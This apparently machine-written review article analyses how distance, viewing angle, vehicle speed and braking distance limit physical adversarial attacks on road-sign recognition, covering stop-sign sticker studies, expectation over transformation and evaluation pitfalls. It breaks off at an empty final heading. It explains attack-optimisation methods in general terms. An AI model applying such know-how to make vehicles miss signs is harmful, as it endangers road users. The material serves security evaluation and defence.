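# How Viewing Distance, Angle and Vehicle Speed Limit Physical Attacks on Vehicle Perception

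## What a camera sees as a car approaches a sign

A physical adversarial example is a real object altered so that a vision model misreads or misses it when seen through a camera. The most studied case is the stop sign. An attacker adjusts a pattern on a computer until the model's answer changes, prints it, and fixes it to the sign as stickers or as a poster over the whole face. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) used black and white stickers that could pass for graffiti to make a model trained on US road signs read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

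A car that made the same mistake might drive through a junction without stopping. But a car's camera takes a series of images of a sign while the distance and angle change. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that the changing view would defeat the attacks then known. Whether they were right depends partly on how large the sign is in the image, the angle at which the camera sees it, how many images the camera takes, and how early the car must decide to brake. An attack's viewing range is the set of distances, angles and speeds at which someone builds or tests it.

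### Models, attacks and ways of scoring them

A classifier gives one label to an image already cropped to a single object, while a detector finds the objects in a whole scene, draws a box around each and labels it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that a car needs a detector, because a road scene contains many things and the signs are not cropped in advance. Cropping a sign and resizing it to a standard size for a classifier also makes a far sign as large as a near one, only blurrier, whereas a detector has to work with the sign at whatever size it has in the scene.

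Attacks on detectors come in two kinds. A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object that is there, so the car may fail to stop. An appearing attack makes it report an object that is not there, so the car may brake unnecessarily. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) built both in *Seeing isn't Believing*, using stickers to hide a real stop sign and a 60 cm poster to make the detector report a false one. Hiding is harder in one respect, because the attack has to keep working through most of the frames in which the car could still react, while a false sign only has to be detected for long enough to trigger the brakes.

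The frame success rate is the share of video frames or photographs in which the attack works. Zhao and colleagues, for example, divided the number of frames that fooled the detector by the total in the video. The approach success rate is the share of complete drives towards the object in which the attack makes the vehicle behave wrongly. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) counted the simulated runs in which the car went past the stop line.

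Researchers define wrong behaviour differently. *RACF* (2026), which proposes a way to make autonomous cars more resilient, counts late braking as a failure even if the car eventually stops. *AdROD* (2026), which presents an attack-resistant detector, distinguishes between a safe stop before the line, a marginal stop on or slightly beyond it, and a missed stop. In an appearing attack, stopping is the error, so *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports the share of trials in which the vehicle stopped for a fake sign.

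An attack's success rate per frame does not determine its success rate over a whole approach. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to take a vote over several frames before acting, in which case when the attack fails matters as much as how often. If an attack works in 70% of frames, the other 30% may be scattered along the approach, giving the car repeated chances to recognize the sign, or they may all come when the car is too close to stop.

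Either rate needs a clean control, which is the same test run with an unaltered object, to separate the attack's effect from ordinary errors. Eykholt and colleagues built the control into their formula:

attack success rate = views in which the model reads the clean sign correctly and the altered sign as the attacker's target ÷ views in which the model reads the clean sign correctly

Both counts pair photographs taken from the same distance and angle, and exclude any view in which the model already fails on the clean sign. Lu and colleagues added the check of taking several pictures in the same setting, because a detector's natural errors are fairly random while adversarial effects are consistent.

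Leaving out the control, an unaltered sign, can change a result a good deal. Wang and colleagues filmed a stop sign carrying an attack pattern against YOLO v2, a detector from a widely used family, and measured an average frame success rate of 71.2% over nine distance bands from 4 to 45 m. The same detector never found the unaltered sign beyond 20 m, so five of the nine bands counted as near-perfect successes that the pattern did not cause. Between 10 and 20 m, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one (76.2% against 71.3% in the nearer band, 34.6% against 31.3% in the farther). The pattern had a visible effect only within 10 m, where it hid the sign in 41.8% of frames at 4 to 5 m and in 10% at 5 to 10 m.

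### How large the sign appears

Pixels on target means the width of the object in the camera image, in pixels. It follows from similar triangles. Light from the two edges of the sign crosses at the lens and lands on the sensor, so the sign's width stands in the same proportion to its distance as the image's width stands to the focal length. Wang and colleagues apply this relation, the pinhole camera model, to a stop sign. Rearranged, it reads:

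pixels on target = focal length in pixels × object width ÷ distance

The focal length in pixels is the lens's focal length divided by the width of one pixel on the sensor. The examples below assume a 6 mm lens and pixels 0.005 mm wide, which give a focal length of 1,200 pixels. They also assume a sign 0.75 m wide, close to the US minimum for a stop sign on ordinary single-lane roads. *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), the national manual for road signs and markings from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), sets that minimum at 30 inches (0.76 m) and requires at least 36 inches on multi-lane roads.

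Such a sign is 15 pixels wide at 60 m, 30 pixels at 30 m and 90 pixels at 10 m. Many detectors shrink the image before processing it, so the sign they process may be even smaller. The version of YOLO that Lu and colleagues describe uses an input of 448 by 448 pixels. Shrinking a 1,920-pixel-wide camera image to fit would reduce the sign's width at 60 m from 15 pixels to between three and four.

The formula depends only on the ratio of a sign's width to its distance, so it can also convert distances in small-scale tests to road distances. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested signs printed on A4 paper and photographed from as close as 0.5 m. A sign filling the 21 cm width of the sheet covers as many pixels at 0.5 m as a full-size sign does at 1.8 m from the same camera. The attack succeeded less often as the camera moved back, which the paper attributes partly to poorer sampling of such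 small prints.

The camera loses fine detail first as distance increases, because each pixel records roughly the average of the patch of sign it covers. One pixel covers about 0.8 cm of the sign at 10 m, 2.5 cm at 30 m and 5 cm at 60 m. If a sign has alternating black and white stripes, each 2 cm wide, a stripe spans more than two pixels at 10 m and the camera records it. At 30 m a stripe is narrower than a pixel, and by 60 m the stripes blend into something close to grey. Blocks 15 cm wide still span three pixels each at 60 m. In prints made by Lu and colleagues, the fine-grained patterns computed against a detector faded with distance, while the coarser ones computed against a classifier remained visible from farther away.

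An attacker can respond with coarse patterns, but a sign 15 pixels wide has few pixels to show any pattern. At that size, the detector also has little evidence of a stop sign, even without an attack. A falling detection rate at long range is therefore hard to interpret without a control test of an unaltered sign at the same distance.

### Angle, speed and the number of frames

On a straight road the viewing angle depends on the distance. Suppose the sign stands 3 m to the side of the camera's path and faces the oncoming traffic squarely, as FHWA advises. The angle between the direction of travel and the line from camera to sign is then:

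angle = arctan (sideways distance ÷ distance along the road)

The viewing angle grows as the car approaches, from about 3° at 60 m to 17° at 10 m and 31° at 5 m. With a 1,920-pixel image and the focal length above, the sign leaves a forward-facing camera's frame at about 39°, when the car is less than 4 m away. The angle does not reach 60° until the car is 1.7 m short of the sign, by which point the camera can no longer see it.

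A sideways offset of 3 m between camera and sign suits a narrow street. Under FHWA guidance, a post-mounted sign normally stands at least 12 feet (3.7 m) from the edge of the travelled way, though 2 feet or less is allowed where space is short. Adding half a lane and half a sign to the 12 feet gives an offset of nearly 6 m, which raises the angle to about 6° at 60 m and 30° at 10 m. Turning, changing lanes and following a curve also alter the angle, as Eykholt and colleagues note, so a camera can view a sign at a steep angle from farther away than it would on a straight approach.

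Some experiments do not preserve this link between distance and angle. Wang and colleagues object that earlier researchers moved the camera directly towards the sign and rotated the sign to imitate other viewpoints, whereas a real car drives past a sign at the roadside. The two views differ even at the same nominal angle. When the camera points straight down the road, the sign's face is parallel to the image sensor, so an ideal lens does not narrow the sign's image, however far to the side the sign stands. Rotating the sign by 60° narrows its image to about half its width.

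Speed determines how many frames the camera collects on the way:

number of frames = frame rate × distance covered ÷ speed

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), a car takes 3.6 seconds to get from 60 m to 10 m from a sign, and a camera running at 30 frames per second records 108 frames. At 100 km/h, it records 54. Apart from motion blur, individual frames look much the same at either speed, but the car travels farther at the higher speed while software waits for several frames before acting. Over ten frames, it travels 4.6 m at 50 km/h and 9.3 m at 100 km/h. *AdROD* reports this problem for a defence that activates only after it has lost a tracked sign for a set number of frames. At high speed, there were too few frames to establish the track, and the wait left less distance for braking.

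The frames are also spread unevenly across sign sizes. Wang and colleagues show that, at constant speed, the number of frames per pixel of sign width is inversely proportional to the square of that width. In the 50 km/h example, the sign takes about eight frames to grow from 15 to 16 pixels, but near 10 m it grows by about four pixels every frame. The sign is at most 30 pixels wide in 65 of the 108 frames, so an average over the whole video mostly reflects frames where the sign is small and distant.

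### When the car must decide to brake

The braking decision distance is the distance from the stopping point at which the car must have decided to brake if it is to stop at a stated deceleration. It has two parts. During the delay before the brakes act, the car covers its speed times the delay. Braking steadily from speed v at deceleration a then takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). Together:

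braking decision distance = v × delay + v² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

At 50 km/h, with a delay of 1 second and a deceleration of 3 m/s², the car travels 13.9 m before the brakes act and 32.2 m while braking, about 46 m in total. Road engineers use the same calculation for human drivers. FHWA's *Engineering and Technical Concepts* uses a delay of 2.5 seconds and a deceleration of 3.4 m/s², which gives 63 m at 50 km/h, though it puts normal human reaction times at 0.75 to 1.5 seconds. For an automated car, the delay includes the time the software takes to confirm the sign. The car in *RACF*, for example, brakes based on accumulated detections.

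The table shows one approach at a steady 50 km/h, with the sign 3 m to the side and the stopping point level with it. If the stop line is before the sign, the car must recognise the sign from farther away, by the distance between the two.

| Distance to sign | Pixels on target | Width of sign per pixel | Viewing angle | Frames since 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 15 | 5.0 cm | 3° | 0 |
| 46 m | 20 | 3.8 cm | 4° | 30 |
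| 30 m | 30 | 2.5 cm | 6° | 65 |
| 20 m | 45 | 1.7 cm | 9° | 86 |
| 10 m | 90 | 0.8 cm | 17° | 108 |
| 5 m | 180 | 0.4 cm | 31° | 119 |

Braking harder, at 6 m/s², reduces the distance at which the car must decide to brake from 46 m to 30 m. That distance cannot drop much further, because stopping from 50 km/h within 10 m would take 9.6 m/s² even with no delay, and FHWA credits most vehicles with 0.7 g (6.9 m/s²) or better in an emergency. Zhao and colleagues likewise warn that a car which first recognises a stop sign at 10 m may be too late. At higher speeds the car must decide farther from the sign, since braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At 80 km/h, with the original delay and deceleration, it must decide at about 105 m, where the sign is only 9 pixels wide.

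A reported success rate may not show whether an attack works in the part of the approach that matters. For a hiding attack, that part runs from the point where the detector would normally first find the sign to the braking decision distance. Wang and colleagues define a similar stretch, the system-critical range, which ends at the shortest distance in which the car can stop under maximum braking. If the detector in the table normally finds the sign at 60 m, the stretch is 14 m long and lasts one second, and the sign is at most 20 pixels wide and almost face-on. An attack that worked only after that, from 46 m to 10 m, would fool the detector in 78 of the 108 frames, a frame success rate of 72%, but the car could already have decided to stop.

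## The first tests and the case for not worrying

Early evidence that adversarial patterns work outside a computer came from cameras at short or fixed range. In 2016, Alexey Kurakin and colleagues photographed altered pictures with a phone and fed the photos to Inception, a classifier of everyday objects, which still misread a large fraction of them. The same year, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames that stopped face-recognition models from identifying the wearer in at least 80% of photographs.

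Three of the researchers wore the frames and stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows. They changed pose slightly while the camera took 30 to 50 pictures per session. To allow for these small movements, Sharif and colleagues had computed each pattern over a set of photographs, shifting the frames by up to three pixels and rotating them by up to four degrees. They left wider variation for later work, noting that an attacker in the street might not control the lighting or the distance to the camera.

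Other researchers already suspected that a change of view would break most attacks. In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) cropped an altered image to one region and ran the classifier on the crop, which brought accuracy almost back to normal. They suggested that the network had learned to recognise objects at many sizes and positions, while the attack pattern still depended on its exact placement.

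*Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks* (Graese, Rozsa and Boult, 2016) describes a similar test on 10,000 handwritten digits, all altered so that the model misread them. Shifting each image sideways by one pixel let the model read 65% of them correctly. Combining shifts, noise, blur and cropping to imitate a scanner raised that to 80%. The paper called such attacks on text "an academic curiosity, not a security threat". But the alterations were only just strong enough to fool the model, so a slight disturbance could undo them, and a stronger pattern might have survived.

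In July 2017 Lu and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested this suspicion on road signs. They objected that earlier physical experiments had ignored how distance and angle change the camera's image. The objection was fair about distance, but Sharif and colleagues had allowed for small changes of pose.

### Printed signs at two distances

Lu and colleagues altered images of stop signs with three methods. The fast sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), finds the direction in which changing each pixel would increase the model's error, then moves every pixel by the same amount in its own direction:

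altered image = original image + ε × sign (gradient of the model's error)

Here ε sets the strength of the change. The iterative method takes many smaller steps of this kind, recalculating the directions each time. The L-BFGS method, from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), is named after a standard optimisation routine and searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. Lu and colleagues did not optimise over viewpoint with any of the three methods, so the calculations did not favour patterns that would still work from farther away or from one side.

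They aimed some attacks at a classifier and others at the YOLO detector, and used YOLO to score them all. They then printed the signs and photographed them from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. Their main measure was the destruction rate, the fraction of altered signs that are no longer adversarial at a given distance. A high destruction rate therefore means that the attack has mostly failed. The iterative attack gave these results:

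| | Camera at 0.5 m | Camera at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prints detected | 65% | 28% |
| Altered prints detected | 29% | 27% |
| Destruction rate | 32% | 86% |

The attack cut detection by more than half at 0.5 m but made almost no difference at 1.5 m. Lu and colleagues found high destruction rates in most of their tests, and the rates generally rose with distance. But an attack does not always weaken as the camera moves back, at least over this short range. The fast sign attack made on a classifier worked better at 1.5 m than at 0.5 m. They thought this was probably because its pattern was coarser.

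The table has a floor effect at 1.5 m, where the detector missed 72% of the clean prints and so left the attack few signs to hide. In one of the paper's examples, YOLO found the clean sign and every altered version at 0.5 m, but none of them at 1.5 m. An attacker gains nothing from a pattern at a distance where the detector fails anyway, but tests at that distance can't show that the pattern has stopped working.

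The destruction rate seems to deal with part of this problem by counting only the signs whose clean print the detector found. It cannot cover every print, because 86% of the attacks at 1.5 m counted as destroyed while the detector found only 27% of the altered signs. If the rate covers only the 28% of signs whose clean print the detector found, then 86% of those is 24% of all signs. The remaining 3% of the 27% would be signs that the detector found only in their altered form.

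If so, the attack hid about two-thirds of the detectable signs at 0.5 m and one in seven at 1.5 m. Distance may not explain all of this decline, because the two groups of signs differ. A sign that YOLO can still find at 1.5 m is probably easy to detect, and the attack may have failed on it at 0.5 m too. Comparing results for the same easy signs at both distances would separate the effect of distance from the effect of selecting easier signs.

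### What a small print stands for

A printed sign is smaller than a real one, so a short test distance corresponds to a longer one on the road. A sign filling the 21 cm width of an A4 sheet looks as large at 0.5 m as a full-size sign does at 1.8 m, and as large at 1.5 m as a full-size sign does at 5.4 m. If the sign fills only half the width of the sheet, the equivalent distances are 3.6 m and 10.9 m.

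A car braking gently from 50 km/h must decide at 46 m, long before it reaches any of these distances. The print test therefore gives little direct evidence about the part of the approach that matters most, but it does suggest that the fine patterns would do even worse there, because the sign would cover far fewer pixels.

The conversion also makes the detection rate for clean prints look oddly low. In Wang and colleagues' test, YOLO v2 found a full-size clean sign in 71.3% of frames just beyond 10 m, but Lu and colleagues' detector found only 28% of clean prints at an equivalent distance of perhaps 5 m. The cameras and the versions of YOLO may differ, and some signs may have filled only a small part of the picture. Still, matching a road sign's angular size does not ensure that a detector will respond to a print as it would to the sign.

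One reason is that shrinking the sign also shrinks the pattern. Going from 30 inches to 21 cm makes every detail 3.6 times smaller, while the printer's finest dot stays the same size. The printer may lose details that it would have kept on a full-size sign, and the attack then fails for a reason unrelated to viewing distance. Sharif and colleagues found that such losses can be large. Printing and scanning a pattern changed each pixel by 22.9 on average, whereas the subtle digital patterns they had computed for whole faces changed each pixel by only 1.7.

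Researchers still test with small prints. *The Outline of Deception* concluded in December 2025, based on tests with A4 prints, that its attack had some robustness to distance and angle in real-world scenes. A small print can be a useful first check, but supporting that conclusion requires tests with a full-size sign.

### The drive and the angle test

Lu and colleagues also tested larger prints on the road. They printed two stop signs and their altered versions, eight images in all, on two 34-by-44-inch posters, and another sign with its altered versions on two more. They cut out the signs and fixed them one at a time to a real stop sign, then drove towards it several times in a Lincoln MKZ. A webcam on the windscreen fed a computer in the car, which ran an open-source version of YOLO and recorded two frames per second.

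YOLO rarely misidentified the altered signs, and its results were generally similar to those for the clean prints. In one run it labelled an altered sign a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others. Lu and colleagues attributed the two mistakes to low resolution and ordinary detector error. They thought YOLO otherwise recognised the signs because the camera never got close enough to pick up the pattern before the sign left the picture.

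This is better evidence than the photographs, because the car supplied a realistic sequence of distances and angles and the clean prints served as a control. But the prints were still undersized. Four signs on one poster could each have been at most about 17 inches wide, a little over half the width of a standard sign. The car had to get closer to even the clean prints than to the real sign before the detector first detected them, which Lu and colleagues attributed to the prints' smaller size, blurrier image and weaker reflection.

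Two frames per second is also a low sampling rate. At 50 km/h a car moves 6.9 m between frames, so the approach from 60 m to 10 m yields only seven frames, compared with 108 at 30 frames per second. Two wrong frames in a row could therefore represent about a second of driving, which would matter if the car had to brake just afterward. A few drives cannot establish whether such errors were chance, though Lu and colleagues' own check of repeating images in the same setting could have helped.

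In the laboratory, Lu and colleagues printed a clean stop sign and a version altered with the fast sign method on a poster, then moved a camera around both. YOLO recognised both signs from 20 cm to 2 m, with one exception. At around 20 cm, it consistently labelled the altered sign a toilet from one angle, an error it did not make with the clean sign. This shows that an attack can depend on angle, but only for one pattern at a distance no car's camera would reach. Lu and colleagues called the experiment simple and wanted a comprehensive one to follow.

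### Why they expected a vote to work

An attack that fools the detector at some point on the approach may not fool the car. Lu and colleagues reasoned that, because a camera has a fixed resolution, a pattern would work at a certain distance and fail at others. The car could then take a rolling majority vote, accepting the sign if the detector had found it in more than half of the most recent frames. If the vote covered ten frames, an attack that succeeded in three would not change the result.

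They also expected the order of the frames to help. Because attacks weaken with distance, they argued, the vote would begin with many correct frames once the car came within the detector's range. The car would already have detected the sign by the time the pattern started to work.

The second step needs a detector that sees clean signs well at long range, and the paper's own print test gives some reason to doubt that detectors can. If a detector found a distant sign in only 28% of frames, a majority vote would reject the sign even without an attack. The coarse fast sign pattern is also a problem, because it became more effective as the camera moved back from 0.5 m to 1.5 m. An attack that kept getting more effective with distance on the road could spoil the early frames the vote relies on.

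Adversarial errors as consistent as those Lu and colleagues observed may also fill the whole voting window. A rolling vote would then reverse its earlier decision unless the car kept the sign in memory. Lu and colleagues ran the detector without a vote on the drive, so this part of the case remained untested.

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a more recent drive, which started 50 m from a printed stop sign designed to fool a detector. The sign fooled the detector at 25 m and at 20 m. If it also did so in between, the detector in a car travelling at 50 km/h with a 30-frame-per-second camera would be wrong for about 11 frames in a row, enough to defeat a ten-frame vote. A car that had detected the sign at 40 m and kept it in memory could still stop.

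### From failed attacks to "no need to worry"

The experiments show only that patterns computed from single images by these three methods did not reliably hide a stop sign from YOLO as the view changed. Lu and colleagues used a much larger ε than usual and found that smaller values did even worse, so weak settings do not explain the failure.

The choice of target may explain some of it. A pattern made on a classifier can fail against YOLO at any distance because YOLO is a different model. Luo and colleagues had measured how much patterns weaken when moved from one classifier to another. Patterns that were at most slightly visible cut accuracy to 10–20% on the network used to make them, but only to 40–60% on other networks, even in the worst case.

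Lu and colleagues pointed out another weakness in their attacks on YOLO itself. YOLO divides the image into a grid and estimates box positions, confidence and object classes for each cell. They tried to disturb all of those numbers at once, although an attacker only needs to lower the score for "stop sign". They called this "not an ideal method of attack" and planned to target that score alone.

The paper's title says there is no need to worry, which goes further than its data. The conclusion is milder, saying that people "might not need to worry" in many real circumstances. Lu and colleagues also left open whether someone could build a pattern that works from most viewpoints. They wrote that there was a good prospect of dismissing adversarial examples as a curiosity only if nobody could build one. In October, they restated the July result as "our difficulties creating physical adversarial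 stop signs".

Other researchers disputed the broad reading within days. In Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*, Ian Goodfellow of Google said that the altered signs did "clearly interfere" with the detector, which is true of the photographs taken from 0.5 m. Nicolas Papernot of Pennsylvania State University expected a better attacker to design a pattern for many angles from the start. David Forsyth, who co-wrote the paper, said the right conclusion was "more research is needed".

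Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, confirmed the finding but also showed its limit. He enlarged an ordinary adversarial picture of a cat by a factor of 1.002, and the classifier recognised the cat again. A sign 10 m away grows by the same factor in the image when the camera moves 2 cm closer. He then optimised a new picture over many random sizes and rotations, and it kept fooling the classifier. His result did not cover detectors, but by December Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, had made a printed stop sign that a detector missed in a drive-by video.

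## Building one pattern for many viewpoints

Athalye published his second cat picture, which kept fooling the classifier at different sizes and rotations, on 17 July 2017. He was replying to the previous week's claim that changing views would protect self-driving cars. He made the picture using expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises one pattern to work on average over many simulated views. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye and Sutskever, 2017) described the method for flat images, and an expanded version by Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok applied it to solid objects.

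### From one view to a distribution of views

An ordinary attack optimises a single image in many small steps, as Lu and colleagues' iterative method did. In *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, Athalye took 100 such steps to make a classifier label a picture of a cat as guacamole, limiting how much each pixel could change. The attack failed when he rotated the picture by 22.5°.

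EOT keeps this procedure but changes the quantity that the attacker maximises:

maximise over x̂: E<sub>t∼T</sub> [log P(ŷ | t(x̂))], subject to ‖x̂ − x‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ ε

- x is the original image, and x̂ is the altered image that the attacker adjusts.
- ŷ is the wrong label that the attacker wants.
- t is one transformation, such as a particular rotation, size and brightness, and t(x̂) is the altered image after that transformation.
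- T is the distribution of transformations: which ones can occur, and how often.
- P(ŷ | t(x̂)) is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label in that view.
- E<sub>t∼T</sub> is the average over transformations drawn from T.
- ‖x̂ − x‖<sub>∞</sub> is the largest change to any pixel, and ε is the most that the attacker allows.

If T contains only the untransformed view, this is the ordinary attack. Because the loss is −log P, maximising the average of log P is the same as minimising the average loss.

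Once the attacker has chosen T, each round of the calculation starts by drawing a few views from it. To make a version of the guacamole cat that would still fool the model when rotated, Athalye wrote a program that drew ten random rotations of up to 45° either way, ran the model on the picture at each one and averaged the losses. The program then worked out how each pixel affected that average, adjusted the picture and repeated the process with ten new rotations. After 300 rounds, the model still labelled the picture guacamole when he rotated it.

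Athalye and Sutskever showed that drawing new views each time matters. They tried to make a classifier label a cat as an oil filter at any zoom from 1× to 5×. The ordinary attack worked only at 1×. Averaging over five fixed zooms produced a picture that worked at those five but failed at points in between. EOT, which sampled the whole range, worked throughout. Similarly, a vehicle test that uses only a few fixed distances can miss changes in how an attack behaves between them.

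EOT also weakens defences that randomly crop or resize the image before classifying it, because the attacker can include the cropping and resizing in T.

For a solid object, x is the surface texture and t renders the object from some camera position. For objects they meant to print, the team also included changes in lighting, camera noise and errors in the printed colours in T. At about the same time, Eykholt and colleagues developed a related method, Robust Physical Perturbations, which took many of its views from real photographs of the sign.

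### What the first objects showed

The largest test used 1,000 flat images and 1,000 random transformations of each. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's label to 96.4% of the transformed versions. For 200 simulated 3D objects the average was 83.4%, though the rate was much lower for some objects.

The team then 3D-printed a turtle with a texture designed to make the classifier label it a rifle, and a baseball designed to pass for an espresso. They took 100 photographs of each:

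| | Attacker's label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The baseball's success rate is 59% if only the attacker's chosen label counts, and 90% if any wrong label does. The first figure applies to someone trying to turn a stop sign into a particular speed limit sign, and the second to someone who just wants the car not to recognise the stop sign. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target, such as "revolver" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball.

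These averages also depend on where the photographer stood. The team walked around the objects and moved the camera up and down, but did not sample viewpoints from a defined distribution. Photographs from a passing car would cover different views and could give a different rate.

Lu and colleagues had left open whether a pattern could be built to work from most viewpoints. The turtle shows that it can, at least for a small object that a classifier labels on its own, but not that a detector would miss a road sign in a whole scene. The later ShapeShifter attack adapted EOT to detectors.

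### A wider range needs a larger change

Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok report in the expanded version of the paper that a wider distribution of views generally requires a larger change to the image. An image that only has to work under rotations of up to 30° needs less change than one that must also work under shifts and resizing. Solid objects generally need larger changes than flat pictures. In his guide, Athalye raised the limit on each pixel from 2 to 8 steps on a 255-step brightness scale when he added rotation. He did not report whether the smaller limit would have been enough, so this example does not show how much extra change rotation requires.

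An attacker usually needs a larger change to fool the model over a longer range of distances, because the same pixels have to work in more views. The smallest change that works in every view from 60 m to 10 m can't be smaller than the smallest one that works from 30 m to 10 m, because any pattern that works over the longer range also works over the shorter one.

This rule holds less strictly for average success rates. Adding views in which the attack is easy can raise the average even if the pattern stays the same. A tester who reduces the nearest test distance from 10 m to 2 m might report a stronger attack, although a car that close to the sign has no time left to react.

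A test has to set both the viewing range and the size of the permitted change. Without a limit on the change, the attacker can cover the stop sign with a printed speed limit sign, which would count as a successful attack from almost anywhere but wouldn't reveal a weakness in the model. If the viewing range is left open, the attacker can choose close, face-on views.

*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reconstructed real scenes in 3D from photographs, fixed one adversarial patch to an object in each, and rendered the result from many camera positions. Larger patches generally fooled the classifier more often, but every size tested did worse at steep angles and outside a favourable range of distances.

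Yuan and Zhang also varied the range of transformations that EOT sampled. Without EOT, the patch almost always failed once the view changed. Weak EOT helped slightly and strong EOT helped a lot, but widening the range much further gave no consistent gain. The patch may not have had room for a pattern that works from so many views, though Yuan and Zhang did not test that explanation.

### Why coarse patterns carry further

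Distance blends fine details together. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) points out that resizing the image in software does the same. A pattern made of larger blocks of one colour loses less detail, because most pixels still fall entirely within a single block.

EOT should favour coarse patterns on its own if the simulated views include small, distant ones. Details that disappear in a distant view cannot reduce the loss there, so only the coarse parts of the pattern help at every distance. Attackers can also add a total variation penalty, which discourages differences between neighbouring pixels. In Yuan and Zhang's tests, a stronger penalty gave a modest improvement as the camera moved away from its original distance.

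To hide people from the YOLO v2 detector, Bagley and colleagues grouped a patch's pixels into blocks of similar colour and adjusted the blocks' boundaries and colours throughout the optimisation. In digital tests, their two patches cut the detector's average precision, a score that combines missed and false detections, to 22% and 16%, compared with 25% for an earlier patch without blocks. Grouping the pixels only after the optimisation gave a weaker attack, at 31%. It seems that the pattern has to be coarse during optimisation so that the remaining details can make up for what is lost.

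They then showed the patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities, at 2 to 9 m and at angles of up to 45° to either side. The coarse patches worked better than the earlier one at most distances and angles. But the effect of all the optimised patches still tended to shrink with distance, with some large, unexplained jumps. The detector also got worse with distance at finding people with no patch, so part of any apparent success at long range was not due to the patch.

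Patterns can also be too coarse. Patches with fewer than about 1,000 blocks did little to hide people. A square grid of 1,000 blocks has about 32 on each side, so the camera needs at least 32 pixels across the pattern to resolve them. With the camera assumed earlier, a stop sign 0.75 m wide reaches that size at 28 m, well after the decision to stop must be made if a car is to brake gently from 50 km/h. Attacks on road signs and newer detectors may need fewer blocks than hiding people from YOLO v2 does, but at 60 m the whole sign covers only about 15 by 15 pixels.

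### Which views to simulate

EOT offers no guarantee outside the distribution the attacker chose, and the published distributions vary a lot. *The Outline of Deception*, the traffic-sign study from December 2025, varied the sign's size by only 10% either way. *Vision Transformers* (2025), which attacks a newer family of image models, scaled its patches from 0.25 to 1.25 times their normal size. The third column below gives the largest size divided by the smallest, and the last column applies that ratio to a car that starts 60 m from a sign.

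| Attack | Simulated sizes or distances | Ratio | Equivalent drive | Simulated rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded version of the EOT paper, flat images | 0.9 to 1.4 times normal size | 1.6 | 60 m to 39 m | ±22.5° |
| Expanded version of the EOT paper, solid objects | Camera distance 2.5 to 3.0 units | 1.2 | 60 m to 50 m | Any |
| *The Outline of Deception* | 0.9 to 1.1 times normal size | 1.2 | 60 m to 49 m | ±15° |
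| *Vision Transformers* | 0.25 to 1.25 times normal size | 5 | 60 m to 12 m | ±20° |

Sampling only a narrow range of image sizes limits a pattern less than it might seem to. In the earlier example of a car at 50 km/h, a hiding attack has to work between 60 m and 46 m, where the sign's size changes by a ratio of only 1.3. The sign's small size is a harder problem, because it is only 15 to 20 pixels wide at those distances. Sampling the same ratio around a large, close image does not prepare a pattern for such small images.

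How often an attacker samples each size also matters. If the attacker samples widths evenly between 15 and 90 pixels, the sign's widths at 60 m and 10 m, only about 6% of the samples fall between 60 m and 46 m, although a car moving at constant speed records 28% of its frames there. Sampling distances evenly would correct this for a car at constant speed. Wang, Luo and colleagues later used a driving model to choose the sizes.

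The rotation column can also be misleading. Rotating a flat image turns the sign like a steering wheel, but a car rarely sees a sign turned that way. Yuan and Zhang found that this kind of rotation affected attacks less than moving the camera to one side. *Vision Transformers* also skewed its patches to imitate a slanted view. *AngleRoCL* (2025) taught an image generator a reusable concept of "angle robustness" so that the patches it produces work from more directions.

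Some recent attacks optimise the pattern over views that a car would have on the road. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025) projects patterns onto signs with infrared light and uses road geometry to limit the viewing angle to 35°. It sets the smallest sign size by checking what the model could still classify correctly, which excludes views where the model fails even without an attack. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) calculates where the corners of a patch would appear in each camera of an approaching car in CARLA, a driving simulator.

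A patch's colours can be wrong even when its geometry is correct. CARLA's daytime lighting bleached the patches, so the researchers removed some of the realistic lighting to make the optimisation work, but small colour differences remained.

Simulating an attack by pasting a flat patch into an image can greatly overestimate its success, even when the software adjusts the patch's shape for the viewpoint. Yuan and Zhang compared this common shortcut with photographs of printed patches on seven objects, including three road signs. At less than 1 m and more than 45° to the side, the pasted patches fooled the classifier 59.85% of the time and the real ones 0.19%. Across all views the two rates were 51.72% and 45.26%, so averaging hid most of the error. Their own 3D reconstructions matched the photographs much better close up. Beyond 3 m, however, the reconstructions also overestimated the attack,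 predicting 42% success for nearly face-on views when the real rate was 25%, so neither simulation can replace photographs at road distances.

### The average and the worst view

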